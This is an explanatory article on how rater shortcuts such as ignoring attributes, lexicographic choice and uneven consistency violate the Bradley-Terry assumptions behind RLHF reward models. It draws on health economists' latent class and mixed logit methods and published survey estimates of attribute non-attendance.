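# Rater heuristics that violate the Bradley-Terry model in preference learning

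## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model assume about its raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses a statistical model to fit a reward model, which scores any answer, to many of these picks, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual statistical model is the one Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

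Economists call the Bradley-Terry formula a logit model and have fitted it to people's choices for half a century. Health economists in particular have found people whose choices do not fit the model. Some respondents to health surveys ignore part of a treatment's description. Some decide on a single point, such as survival, and others choose so erratically that their answers reveal little about what they want. Raters of AI answers may do the same. Whether that harms a reward model depends on what the formula assumes about raters.

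### From comparisons to a trained language model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects comparisons from raters and fits the reward model to them. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one of several stages in the training that follows pretraining. Where a program can check an answer, developers can reward correctness directly, so raters matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

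A single comparison holds very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in their statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book with the same main title). The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label alone does not show whether the reason was the correct name, the extra length or the note of caution.

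To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. In the last stage of training, the language model's reward is that number minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. At the optimum, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\kappa}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its derivation also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues show, so it makes the same assumptions about raters.

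### The formula and where it comes from

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a theory of choice that economists call random utility. In this theory, when a rater compares answers A and B, the answers have utilities $U_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $U_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$. The $r$ terms are the scores, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random disturbances that cover anything else that sways the rater on this occasion, such as a misread line or a lapse of attention. The rater picks the answer with the higher utility, so they pick A whenever $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$, where $d = r_A - r_B$.

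A probability comes out of this only after one settles how the disturbances behave. The standard choice is to make them independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $e^{-e^{-t}}$. For a given $\varepsilon_A$, the chance that the rater picks A is then $e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon_A + d)}}$. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_A$ gives

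$$P(A \succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\,e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}\,e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon+d)}}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where the substitution $t=e^{-\varepsilon}$ solves the integral and $\sigma$ is the name for the S-shaped logistic function on the right. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of two points 88%. Put differently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only differences between scores have a meaning.

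Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater chose answer $c$ and rejected answer $j$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_c-r_j),$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. A reward model that puts the chosen answer two points ahead pays a loss of 0.13 on that pair, and one that puts it two points behind pays 2.13. The rater's identity appears nowhere in the expression.

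Daniel McFadden gave economists a version of Bradley-Terry for any number of options in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). The probability of choosing option $i$ is $e^{V_i}/\sum_j e^{V_j}$, where $V_i$ is a weighted sum of the option's attributes. With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{V_A}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)})$, which is Bradley-Terry with $V$ in place of $r$. McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on psychologists' work on choice, and that from 1971 he applied the method to how people travelled in Pittsburgh. In the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo tells Stanford students to read "utility" in choice models as "reward" in reinforcement learning.

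McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* assumes a rational consumer who weighs the attributes of each available home and takes the one with the highest utility. The algebra above works for any scores, even without this assumption. The assumption matters when someone interprets the scores to learn how much accuracy a rater would give up for a friendlier tone.

### A survey built on the same mathematics

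Health economists ask people that kind of question directly. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options described by attributes whose levels the researcher varies. This is the most common method of measuring preferences in health care, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025), a review of 1,279 papers from 2018 to 2023.

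In a Dutch study, *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 people aged 50 or over to imagine having a life-threatening illness and make six choices, each between two treatments. Five attributes described each treatment: how long the patient would live, how independently, with how much pain, with what memory problems, and at what cost to society. Each attribute had three levels, which makes 243 possible treatments. The researchers left out unlikely combinations and picked a subset that would estimate the attributes' weights most precisely. Respondents could not decline to choose.

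A conditional logit then yields a coefficient for each level. Living in a nursing home scored −1.19 relative to staying as independent as possible, severe pain scored −0.82 relative to none, and living two years scored +0.46 relative to six months. If two treatments differ only in that the first leads to a nursing home, the model predicts that 23% of respondents will choose the first. If the first offers two years with severe pain and the second six months without, the first's scores add up to −0.36 and the model predicts that 41% will choose it. The longer life makes up for only part of the pain, since avoiding severe pain is worth about 1.8 times as much as the extra year and a half, according to the ratio of their coefficients. Economists call such a ratio a trade-off rate, and it describes a person only if that person actually trades one thing against the other.

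The parts of the survey correspond closely to those of preference labelling.

| Discrete choice experiment | Preference labelling |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Rater |
| Two treatments for one illness | Two answers to one prompt |
| Attribute, such as pain | Feature of an answer, such as accuracy |
| Level that the researcher set | Whatever the language model happened to write |
| Utility of a treatment | Reward of an answer |
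| Coefficients on named attributes | Weights on learned features |
| Conditional logit with two options | Bradley-Terry model |

The main difference is in the fourth and sixth rows. Hanewinkel and colleagues wrote the list of attributes themselves, and they varied pain separately from cost to show the effect of each. A reward model instead represents an answer as a long list of numbers that it has learned to compute from the text. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and Liu and colleagues point out that fitting such a model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' lists. The lists run from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3, and none of the numbers has a label such as "accuracy" or "tone". Nobody varies the underlying qualities of AI answers separately, either. In the South African example, the correct answer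 was also the longer and more cautious one.

A health economist can see from a table of coefficients that cost hardly affected respondents' choices. The developer of a reward model has no such table, so someone must define accuracy and measure it in each answer before the developer can learn whether raters disregarded it.

### Why consistency and weights are hard to tell apart

The Gumbel noise in the derivation had a fixed spread. Letting the spread vary brings in a further quantity, the scale, which is large when the noise is small. With weights $\beta_k$ on attributes $x_k$ and scale $\lambda$, the formula becomes

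$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\lambda\sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk})\Big).$$

Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* works out the extremes of the scale $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the attributes stop affecting the choice and the rater picks either option with equal probability. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the rater always picks the option with the higher weighted sum. A larger scale therefore means more consistent choices.

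The scale and the weights enter the model only as a product, so we can infer only the product from choices. Suppose one rater has a weight of 2 on accuracy, a weight of 1 on tone, and a scale of 1, while another has weights of 1 and 0.5 and a scale of 2. Both have products of 2 and 1, so they choose with the same probabilities for every pair of answers, and no number of such labels could tell them apart. Econometricians therefore say that the scale is not identified, and they usually set it to 1. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified.

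Trade-off rates can still be identified, because the scale cancels out of a ratio. Both raters would give up one unit of accuracy for two units of tone. Comparing raters with each other is harder. If a third rater has products of 4 and 2, she could share the others' values and judge with less noise, or she could care twice as much about everything and judge with the same noise. The two explanations are equivalent in a logit model.

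Because of this ambiguity, noisier raters produce a reward model whose scores are closer together, even if they value the same things in the same proportions. In the expression above for the ideal trained model, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\kappa$, so if the developer doesn't change the penalty, the language model moves less far from its starting point. The order of the answers doesn't change as long as the extra noise is the same for all raters.

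### What pooling adds

For a single rater, Bradley-Terry assumes only a score for each answer and noise with the right shape and a steady spread. It assumes a good deal more about a group. The standard practice, which *PEBS* (2026) describes and aims to improve on, is to pool many raters' preferences into a single likelihood and fit one set of scores. This assumes that every rater gives accuracy the same weight and uses the same scale. Liu and colleagues write that the formula "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback".

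*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) relaxes only one half of this assumption. It lets raters differ in what they value and uses the time they take to choose as extra evidence, but still gives them all the same noise level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a pooled score is not a neutral measure of human preference. When raters differ, it says, the score reflects a rule for combining their views, and the sampling scheme and loss function determine that rule without anyone choosing it.

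Economists distinguish two kinds of differences between people. Taste heterogeneity means that people give attributes different relative weights. For instance, Hanewinkel and colleagues statistically sorted their respondents into a group of about 22% who put length of life first and a larger group who put independence first. Scale heterogeneity means that choices are more consistent for some people or tasks than for others. The three behaviours discussed here are special cases of these differences or go beyond them, and each conflicts with a different assumption of the pooled model.

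### Ignoring an attribute

Attribute non-attendance is choosing without taking one or more attributes into account. A rater who never checks whether an answer is accurate gives accuracy zero weight. A logit model allows this, so a reward model fitted to her labels alone could predict them well, though it would give no credit for accuracy. The zero weight might mean that she does not care about accuracy or that she did not take the time to check it, and her labels are the same in both cases.

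The model fails when we pool her labels with other people's. Suppose three answers to a prompt differ only in accuracy, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and half ignore it. The first half prefer each answer to the next worse one 88% of the time, and the best to the worst 98% of the time. The others split evenly on every pair. Pooled, the raters prefer the middle answer to the worst in 69% of comparisons, the best to the middle in 69%, and the best to the worst in 74%. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring the best to the worst must equal the sum of the log-odds for the two smaller steps. Two steps of 69% would imply 83%, not 74%, so no three scores can reproduce the pooled preferences.

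Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the general condition for scores to fit the pooled preferences exactly, which is that the log-odds around any loop of three answers must sum to zero. In the example, the sum is off by 0.55. Neither more data nor a larger reward model will remove this discrepancy, because the average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. The fitted scores are a compromise, and how misleading they are depends on the mix of raters and answers.

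All this assumes that each rater ignores the same attribute every time. Even one rater can violate the model by switching attributes between comparisons, preferring A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A because it is shorter. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles in human preferences to this switching between dominant attributes.

### Deciding by one attribute

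A lexicographic rater compares the options on the most important attribute and looks at the next only if they tie. A strictly lexicographic rater who puts accuracy first will choose the slightly more accurate answer however rude or rambling it is.

No finite weights describe a lexicographic rater. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 10 and tone a weight of 1, with a scale of 1. An answer that leads by 0.1 on accuracy and trails by 2 on tone then has a combined score of −1, and the model predicts that the rater picks it 27% of the time. The lexicographic rater picks it every time. Raising the weight on accuracy to 100 fixes this case, but a smaller lead on accuracy brings the problem back. Where an attribute has only a few levels, as in a survey, a large enough ratio of weights puts all the options in the right order. But the probabilities stay below 100%, because the logistic function reaches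 1 only at infinity, the limit that Bierlaire describes. A program that fits this rater's labels alone can therefore always improve the fit by increasing the weights, and it stops only if a rule outside the model ends the process.

Pooling data from raters who disagree pulls the estimates back to finite values, which makes the raters look as if they weigh several qualities against each other. Pooling can also erase their preferences from the scores. Suppose a third of raters decide by accuracy, a third by tone and a third by brevity, and three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on tone and C, A, B on brevity. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use these same proportions as their example of preferences that no score can fit. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry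 model gives the answers equal scores, even though every rater had a firm, consistent ranking.

### Choosing with unequal consistency

Raters can also agree on the relative importance of every attribute of an answer and still violate the model, if some of them are more careful than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a study of ten sets of choice data, describes such people's attribute weights as "scaled up or down in tandem". Their trade-off rates are identical, but their $\lambda$ differs, which violates the assumption of a common noise level. Scale can also vary between tasks. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* links it to how complex a choice is, and a rater might well be more consistent when comparing two short poems than two long proofs.

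Health economists have known about this problem since at least 2008, when *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* observed that virtually all published models with respondent-specific effects assumed constant noise. It warned that if the noise varies, the estimates can be badly biased, because weights and noise are confounded. In reward modeling, as in health economics, one remedy is to give each rater $i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i$, so that the log-odds become $\lambda_i(r_A-r_B)$. Liu and colleagues consider a single number per rater too restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

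Unequal scale can produce the same pooled figures as inattention. In the earlier example of three answers that differ only in accuracy, replacing the raters who ignore accuracy with raters who guess at random, whose scale is zero, again gives 69%, 69% and 74%. An analyst can tell the two groups apart only when the answers also differ in another way, such as tone, because raters who ignore accuracy still choose consistently by tone, while those who guess do not. This requires several labels from the same person and a measure of tone.

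## How do health economists detect that respondents ignore attributes?

In a discrete choice experiment, each respondent makes several choices between options that the researchers designed, so an analyst has the data to distinguish people who ignore an attribute from people who guess. Health economists call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance" and look for it in three ways. They ask respondents what they ignored, watch them choose, or fit a model to the choices to estimate how many people gave an attribute no weight. They call non-attendance "stated" when respondents report it and "inferred" when a model estimates it.

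Health economists ask respondents which attributes they ignored or infer it from their choices with a statistical model, and the estimates depend heavily on the method. In a Norwegian survey, a quarter of doctors said they had ignored what a medicine costs the patient, but the share estimated from their choices was below 1%. In Ethiopia, the estimated share of community health workers who ignored salary fell from 100% to zero once the model allowed preferences to vary between people.

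### Asking respondents

The simplest method is to ask respondents at the end of the survey which attributes they ignored. *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen, 2013) surveyed 571 Norwegian general practitioners and hospital consultants. The doctors chose twelve times between two medicines for a 50-year-old patient with a newly diagnosed chronic condition. Five attributes described each medicine: its effectiveness (the share of patients who respond to it), its yearly cost to the patient, its total yearly cost, whether the patient preferred it, and the doctor's own experience with it. Afterwards the doctors reported any attributes they had chosen to ignore. Only 9% said they had ignored effectiveness and 16% the patient's preference, but 23% said they had ignored total cost, 25% the patient's cost and 26% their own experience.

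Early studies trusted such answers and set the weight on an attribute to zero for everyone who claimed to have ignored it. In *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, Hess and Hensher (2010) tested this assumption with data from 205 people in Sydney. Each person had made 16 choices between their current travel route and two alternatives, and had then said which attributes they ignored. Hess and Hensher estimated two weights for each attribute, one for the people who said they had ignored it and one for everyone else. If the reports were accurate, the first group's weights should have been zero, but none of the five was. People who said they had ignored the toll still reacted to it about 40% as strongly as the others. Those who said they had ignored travel time in free-flowing traffic reacted to it at least as strongly as the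 others. Perhaps respondents ignored an attribute in only some of the choices, or gave it less importance and called that ignoring.

A researcher can instead repeat the question after every choice, which detects people who change their approach during the survey. Hole and colleagues point out that repeating the question might itself change how people choose.

### Watching respondents choose

Some researchers have respondents think aloud as they choose. This can reveal several shortcuts at once, but Hole and colleagues warn that talking may alter the choice. Eye tracking is less intrusive and records how long someone looks at each attribute. In an eye-tracking study of a breast screening survey, women who said they had ignored the risks did spend less time looking at them, but respondents' reports of ignoring the cost seemed less reliable. Looking at an attribute is weak evidence that it influenced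 the choice, because people can read a price and then decide that it doesn't matter to them.

The Mouselab method hides each piece of information on the screen until the respondent uncovers it. Information she never uncovered cannot have affected her choice, though uncovering it does not prove that she used it. This masking also makes the survey harder than the one the researchers wanted to study, and probably makes respondents skip more of the information.

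Researchers also have to observe respondents during the survey, whereas a model uses only their choices and can be applied years later to any data in which each person chose several times. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, urge colleagues to share old data for this purpose. Of the 70 choice experiments they found in six environmental economics journals from 2021 to 2025, only two made non-attendance a main part of the analysis.

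### Inferring non-attendance from choices

Health economists usually use a latent class model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several unobserved groups, each with its own attribute weights. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) describes the version for non-attendance. A respondent either attends to or ignores each of $K$ attributes, so the full model has $2^K$ classes, one for each combination. Let $a_{sk}$ be 1 if the members of class $s$ attend to attribute $k$ and 0 if they ignore it. Their weight on the attribute is $a_{sk}\beta_k$, which is zero in classes that ignore it and the same $\beta_k$ in every class that attends to it.

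Within a class, each choice follows the ordinary logit formula. The model assumes that a respondent attends to the same attributes throughout the survey, so the probability of her whole series of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Her class is unknown, so the model averages this product over all classes, using the share $\pi_s$ of people in each. If respondent $n$ picks option $i_t$ in task $t$, the likelihood of her $T$ choices is

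$$L_n=\sum_{s=1}^{2^K}\pi_s\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\exp\big(\sum_k a_{sk}\beta_k\,x_{n i_t t k}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\sum_k a_{sk}\beta_k\,x_{njtk}\big)},$$

where $x_{njtk}$ is the level of attribute $k$ in option $j$. A program then searches for the weights and shares that make everyone's choices as probable as possible.

A small example shows why the product matters. Suppose medicines differ only in effectiveness and cost, and every task is a choice between a more effective medicine and a cheaper one. Each difference is worth 2 points of utility to people who attend to it. Someone who attends to both attributes, or to neither, picks the more effective medicine half the time. Someone who ignores only cost picks it 88% of the time, and someone who ignores only effectiveness picks it 12% of the time. If the four classes are equally common, a person who picks the more effective medicine once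 has a 44% chance of belonging to the class that ignores only cost. If she picks it in all six of six tasks, the chance is 94%.

People in the class that ignores every attribute choose at random, like a respondent whose scale is zero. In the example, people who weigh both attributes choose the same way, so the researcher also needs tasks in which one medicine is both better and cheaper to tell the two groups apart.

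The number of classes grows quickly. Five attributes make 32 classes, whose shares add 31 numbers to estimate, and many of the classes will be nearly empty. Hole's endogenous attendance model, which he first published in 2011, keeps all the classes but replaces their free shares with one attendance probability $p_k$ for each attribute. The share of class $s$ becomes

$$\pi_s=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\,a_{sk}}(1-p_k)^{1-a_{sk}}.$$

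The model assumes that ignoring one attribute makes a person no more likely to ignore another. If 80% of people attend to effectiveness and 60% to cost, then 48% attend to both, 32% only to effectiveness, 12% only to cost and 8% to neither. Five attributes therefore require five numbers instead of 31. The assumption is doubtful if some people are in a hurry and skip several attributes, but Hess and colleagues adopted the same simplification and found that it fitted their data only slightly worse. If nobody cares about an attribute at all, the share of people who attend to it is not identified, because attending and ignoring lead to the same choices.

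### Estimates from four health surveys

Lagarde (2013), in *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, used a survey of healthcare providers in Ghana that measured their potential resistance to changes in clinical guidelines. She built a latent class model step by step to cover all the combinations of attributes that the providers might have used. The results suggest that fewer than 3% considered every attribute and that most considered only one or two.

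Similar models estimated that many respondents ignored attributes in two later surveys. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute nonattendance in COVID-19 vaccine choice*, recruited 1,576 adults online in China in January 2021. Each chose four times between two vaccines and could refuse both. The vaccines differed in effectiveness, length of protection, side effects and price. The researchers followed Lagarde's step-by-step approach and ended up with ten of the 16 possible classes. According to this model, only 9% of people considered all four attributes, and 73% ignored the price. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, asked 404 health workers to choose seven times between two jobs and staying where they were. The jobs had six attributes, so the model had 64 classes, and each class's share was calculated from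 attendance probabilities, as in Hole's model. The model implied that 83% of community health workers ignored the workload, 72% ignored how much the job would improve people's health, and all of them ignored the salary.

Estimates for the Norwegian doctors were lower. Using the endogenous attendance model, Hole and colleagues estimated that 37% ignored total costs, 22% effectiveness, 25% the patient's preference and 27% their own experience. These estimates are mostly higher than what the doctors reported. The exception is the patient's costs, which 25% of doctors said they had ignored, compared with a model estimate of 0.5%. Hole and colleagues suspect that the doctors wanted to signal that these costs were not their main concern.

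The self-reports were still useful, because the model fitted much better when Hole and colleagues let each doctor's probability of attending to an attribute depend on what the doctor had said. Among doctors who said they had ignored total costs, the estimated probability that they had done so was 69%, compared with 28% among the rest. For the patient's preference, the figures were 76% and 19%. A doctor's statement is therefore good evidence but far from conclusive, so it is better used to adjust a probability than treated as fact.

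### Ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

Hess and colleagues argued that many of these estimates are misleading because the model allows only two possible weights for each attribute, $\beta_k$ and zero, while real preferences vary in strength. If $\beta_k$ is large, a weak preference will often be closer to zero than to $\beta_k$, and the model will classify someone who cares a little about the attribute as ignoring it.

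In the example with two medicines, a respondent might attend to cost but value the difference at only 0.2 points, instead of 2 or zero. She would pick the more effective medicine 86% of the time, compared with 88% for someone who ignores cost. Her chance of picking it in all six choices would be 40%, compared with 47%. Six choices can barely distinguish the two people, but a model in which everyone who attends to cost has a weight of 2 would put her in the class that ignores it.

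To test the argument, Hess and colleagues estimated the second weight in three travel surveys instead of fixing it at zero. If the people in the zero class had ignored the attribute, the estimate should have stayed near zero. In the first survey, 368 British rail and bus commuters had each made ten choices between journeys. The original model implied that 44% of them ignored the fare. When both weights were estimated, the model assigned a fare weight of −11.7 to 48% of them and −0.85 to the other 52%, which is small but clearly different from zero. Across the three surveys, the second weight was distinguishable from zero for 13 of 18 attributes, and the freer model fitted better in every survey.

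Their remedy combines the latent class model with a mixed logit, in which weights vary between people according to a continuous distribution. The combined model keeps the classes with zero weights but lets people who attend to an attribute care about it to different degrees. Hole and colleagues and Arora and colleagues each also fitted such a model. The table shows how the combined model changed the estimated share of people who ignored various attributes.

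| Respondents | Attribute | Everyone who attends has the same weight | Weights vary among those who attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian doctors | Total cost | 37% | 8% |
| Norwegian doctors | Patient's preference | 25% | 20% |
| Ethiopian community health workers | Salary | 100% | 0% |
| Ethiopian community health workers | Workload | 83% | 68% |
| British rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
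| British rail and bus commuters | Average delay | 81% | 48% |
| British rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| British rail commuters | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline customers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline customers | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The fall was steepest for attributes that nearly everyone has some reason to care about, such as fares. Estimates for wifi and refunds stayed high, which Hess and colleagues consider realistic because many travellers have no use for either.

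The Ethiopian results also show that much of the apparent non-attendance was variation in tastes. For the community health workers, a mixed logit in which everyone attends to every attribute fitted far better than the latent class model without varied tastes, and adding non-attendance to the mixed logit improved the fit only a little. For the other workers, the mixed logit without non-attendance scored better than the combined model on one of the two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The combined model still implied high non-attendance among the facility administrators, but there were only 40 of them, and the paper's text and tables give different attributes as the one they all ignored.

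The Chinese figures are harder to interpret. When Xiao and colleagues allowed for varied tastes by dividing people into four groups with different weights, they reported that the share who ignored the price fell from 73% to 64% and the share who considered everything rose from 9% to 29%. But the class shares they publish for the same model add up to 44% who ignored the price and 27% who considered everything. By either figure, a substantial share of respondents ignored the price.

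The combined model also has a weakness, because researchers must choose the shape of the distribution. Hess and colleagues used a lognormal distribution, which can place many people close to zero without placing anyone exactly there, and they acknowledge that this choice affects how many people remain in the zero classes. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, avoided choosing a shape. They studied how people travel, and allowed four possible weights on each of four kinds of travel time and two possible values for each of three constants that capture a general liking for a mode of transport, giving 2,048 classes. They estimated the possible weights and how many people were in each class, without forcing any weight to be zero.

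Vij and Krueger found non-attendance only to waiting time, for about 23% of people. They contrast this with 2009 research by Scarpa and others, in which the model with fixed zeros implied that up to 90% of people ignored the cost of preserving landscapes. Even the 23% depends on Vij and Krueger's assumption that nobody enjoys waiting, which restricted the weights their model allowed. When they dropped this restriction, the same 23% appeared willing to pay two dollars an hour to wait longer.

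An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out a class for people who truly ignore an attribute. The model then treats their zero weights as part of the ordinary spread of tastes. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) compared models on ten marketing datasets and found that leaving out non-attendance often made predictions worse, including predictions of choices not used to fit the model. When some people like a feature and others dislike it, leaving out non-attendance can also make tastes look more alike than they are, because the people who ignore the feature fall between the two groups.

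The high rates from the simpler model are therefore best read as the share of people who gave an attribute little or no weight. Distinguishing little weight from none requires a model that allows tastes to vary, and the result will still depend partly on how the model describes that variation.

### When trade-off rates change

Researchers who only want to know how much cost people will accept for a better medicine may not need to identify which attributes each person ignored. Hole and colleagues compared trade-off rates from models with and without non-attendance and found them broadly similar. Allowing for non-attendance roughly doubled most of the weights, including the one on total costs, because they now described only the doctors who attended to each attribute. Trade-off rates are ratios of these weights, so most of the increase cancelled out. In the standard logit, the doctors would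 accept 46,000 kroner a year in extra total costs for a medicine that works for 90% of patients instead of 60%, compared with 40,000 in the endogenous attendance model. When both models allowed tastes to vary, the figures were 54,000 without non-attendance and 52,000 with it.

A rough calculation shows when the cancelling works. When two options are nearly equally attractive, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, so the weight in a pooled model is close to the average weight across people. If a share $p_k$ attends to attribute $k$ with weight $\beta_k$ and the rest have a weight of zero, that average is $p_k\beta_k$. The pooled trade-off rate against cost is then about

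$$\frac{p_k}{p_{\text{cost}}}\cdot\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{cost}}}.$$

If respondents attend to cost and the other attribute equally often, the pooled model's trade-off rate equals that of the people who attend to them. If respondents ignore cost more often, the pooled model overestimates how much cost they would accept.

In the Norwegian data, for example, the endogenous attendance model estimates that nearly all the doctors attended to the patient's costs but only 63% to total costs, so the standard logit should overstate the trade-off rate between them by a factor of about 1.6. The two models' published estimates for a patient cost of 1,000 kroner differ by a factor of 1.5. The formula is only approximate, though. It predicts that the standard logit would also overstate the value of following the patient's preference, but the logit estimate was slightly lower than the attendance model's.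 Hole and colleagues judge the differences small for practical purposes, and suggest that doctors who prescribe every day need shortcuts less than most respondents do.

Where many people ignore the price, the change can be much larger. Campbell, Hensher and Scarpa (2011), in *Non-attendance to attributes in environmental choice analysis*, report that people in Ireland appeared willing to pay significantly more for landscape improvements when the model assumed that they had attended to every attribute. Hess and colleagues cite an estimate from the same study that 61% ignored the cost. In the Chinese vaccine survey, a mixed logit without non-attendance implied that people would pay $327 for a vaccine that is 95% effective instead of 65%, while the estimate from the simpler latent class model was $70. The mixed logit gave everyone the same weight on price. The many people who took little notice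 of the price pulled that weight towards zero, which inflated every estimate of willingness to pay. The $70 applies only to people who attended to the price. What the others would pay can't be estimated from the model, because someone who gives price no weight would accept any price.

Hindsley and colleagues reanalyse two older surveys with a simple model that has two classes of respondents, one that attends to every attribute and one that ignores them all. In a survey about restoring a bay in Florida, about a quarter of respondents ignored everything, and allowing for them lowered estimated willingness to pay by 15% to 20%. In a survey about charter fishing trips, 45% did. Allowing for them raised anglers' estimated willingness to pay for a captain with a known reputation by 38% and lowered it for a full-day trip by 20%. The class that ignores everything could equally consist of people who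 chose carelessly, so these results may reflect differences in how consistently respondents chose as much as ignored attributes.

Reviews suggest that ignoring non-attendance often, but not always, leads to overestimates of willingness to pay. In one review, summarised by Hindsley and colleagues, the ten articles that allowed a clean comparison found such overestimates. A second review covered 20 environmental studies. In 45% of them, allowing for non-attendance improved model fit and cut estimated willingness to pay by about half, while 20% found no difference and another 20% had mixed results.

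Predictions are less sensitive to non-attendance than trade-off rates are. In Ghana, allowing for non-attendance changed some of Lagarde's estimates of willingness to pay but not the predicted probabilities of choosing each option. This can happen because the models with and without non-attendance are fitted to the same choices, and a pooled weight that blends zeros with large weights can reproduce those choices well on average. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights describe the trade-offs any individual respondent would make.

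### A shortcut or a preference?

Even a perfect estimate of who ignored an attribute would not explain why they ignored it. If someone ignores a vaccine's side effects because she doesn't mind them, her weight of zero belongs in any average of people's preferences. If she ignores them because reading about them is tedious, the zero is an error that the researcher should correct.

In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked respondents why they had ignored attributes. They concluded from the answers that it is not always right to assume an ignored attribute had no effect. This approach requires people to know their own motives, which is at least as hard as knowing what they ignored.

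Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision heuristic or preference?*, looked for a test that does not rely on people's stated motives. They surveyed managers in Britain's National Health Service about support services for dealing with performance concerns. Based on findings in cognitive psychology that people take fewer shortcuts on subjects they know well, they expected non-attendance caused by shortcuts to be rarer among managers familiar with such services. They combined a latent class model with qualitative evidence and concluded that most of the non-attendance in their survey reflected preferences. They also showed that wrong assumptions about non-attendance lead to wrong estimates of how much people would benefit from a service. The test is indirect because managers did not become familiar with these services at random, and those who know a service may also value it differently.

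Other researchers, including Hole and colleagues in their remark about doctors, have cited familiarity when arguing that respondents take shortcuts. Arora and colleagues found that facility administrators ignored more attributes than community health workers and midwives did, and suggest that health workers who treat patients are more used to such choices, for example between treatments. But their survey was about jobs, which administrators have presumably thought about as often as midwives have.

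The distinction between shortcuts and preferences may be too sharp. *Differential attention to attributes in utility-theoretic choice models* starts from what a person would lose by ignoring an attribute. If two treatments cost nearly the same, or if one is so much better that no realistic price would change the decision, reading the price is a waste of effort even for someone who cares about money. In the paper's survey on programmes that reduce health risks, attention did seem to vary with the levels on offer. Someone who chooses this way fits none of the classes in the latent class model, which assumes that people attend to the same attributes in every task. Hess and colleagues similarly note that non-attendance in a survey applies only to the range of levels the survey used, so a person who ignores a difference of ten dollars may well notice a difference of a thousand.

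A more direct test would make an attribute harder to attend to without changing how much respondents value it. *Differential attention to attributes in stated preference research* describes such an experiment, which its project page lists as in progress. Participants choose between ways of reducing risks to their health, but masks hide the information, and each mask takes a random amount of time to remove. Because the waits are random, people who face long ones should value each attribute as much, on average, as people who face short ones. If they react to it less, the wait must be the reason. The researchers can also estimate how much the waits change willingness to pay by comparing the results with those from an earlier version of the survey without masks.

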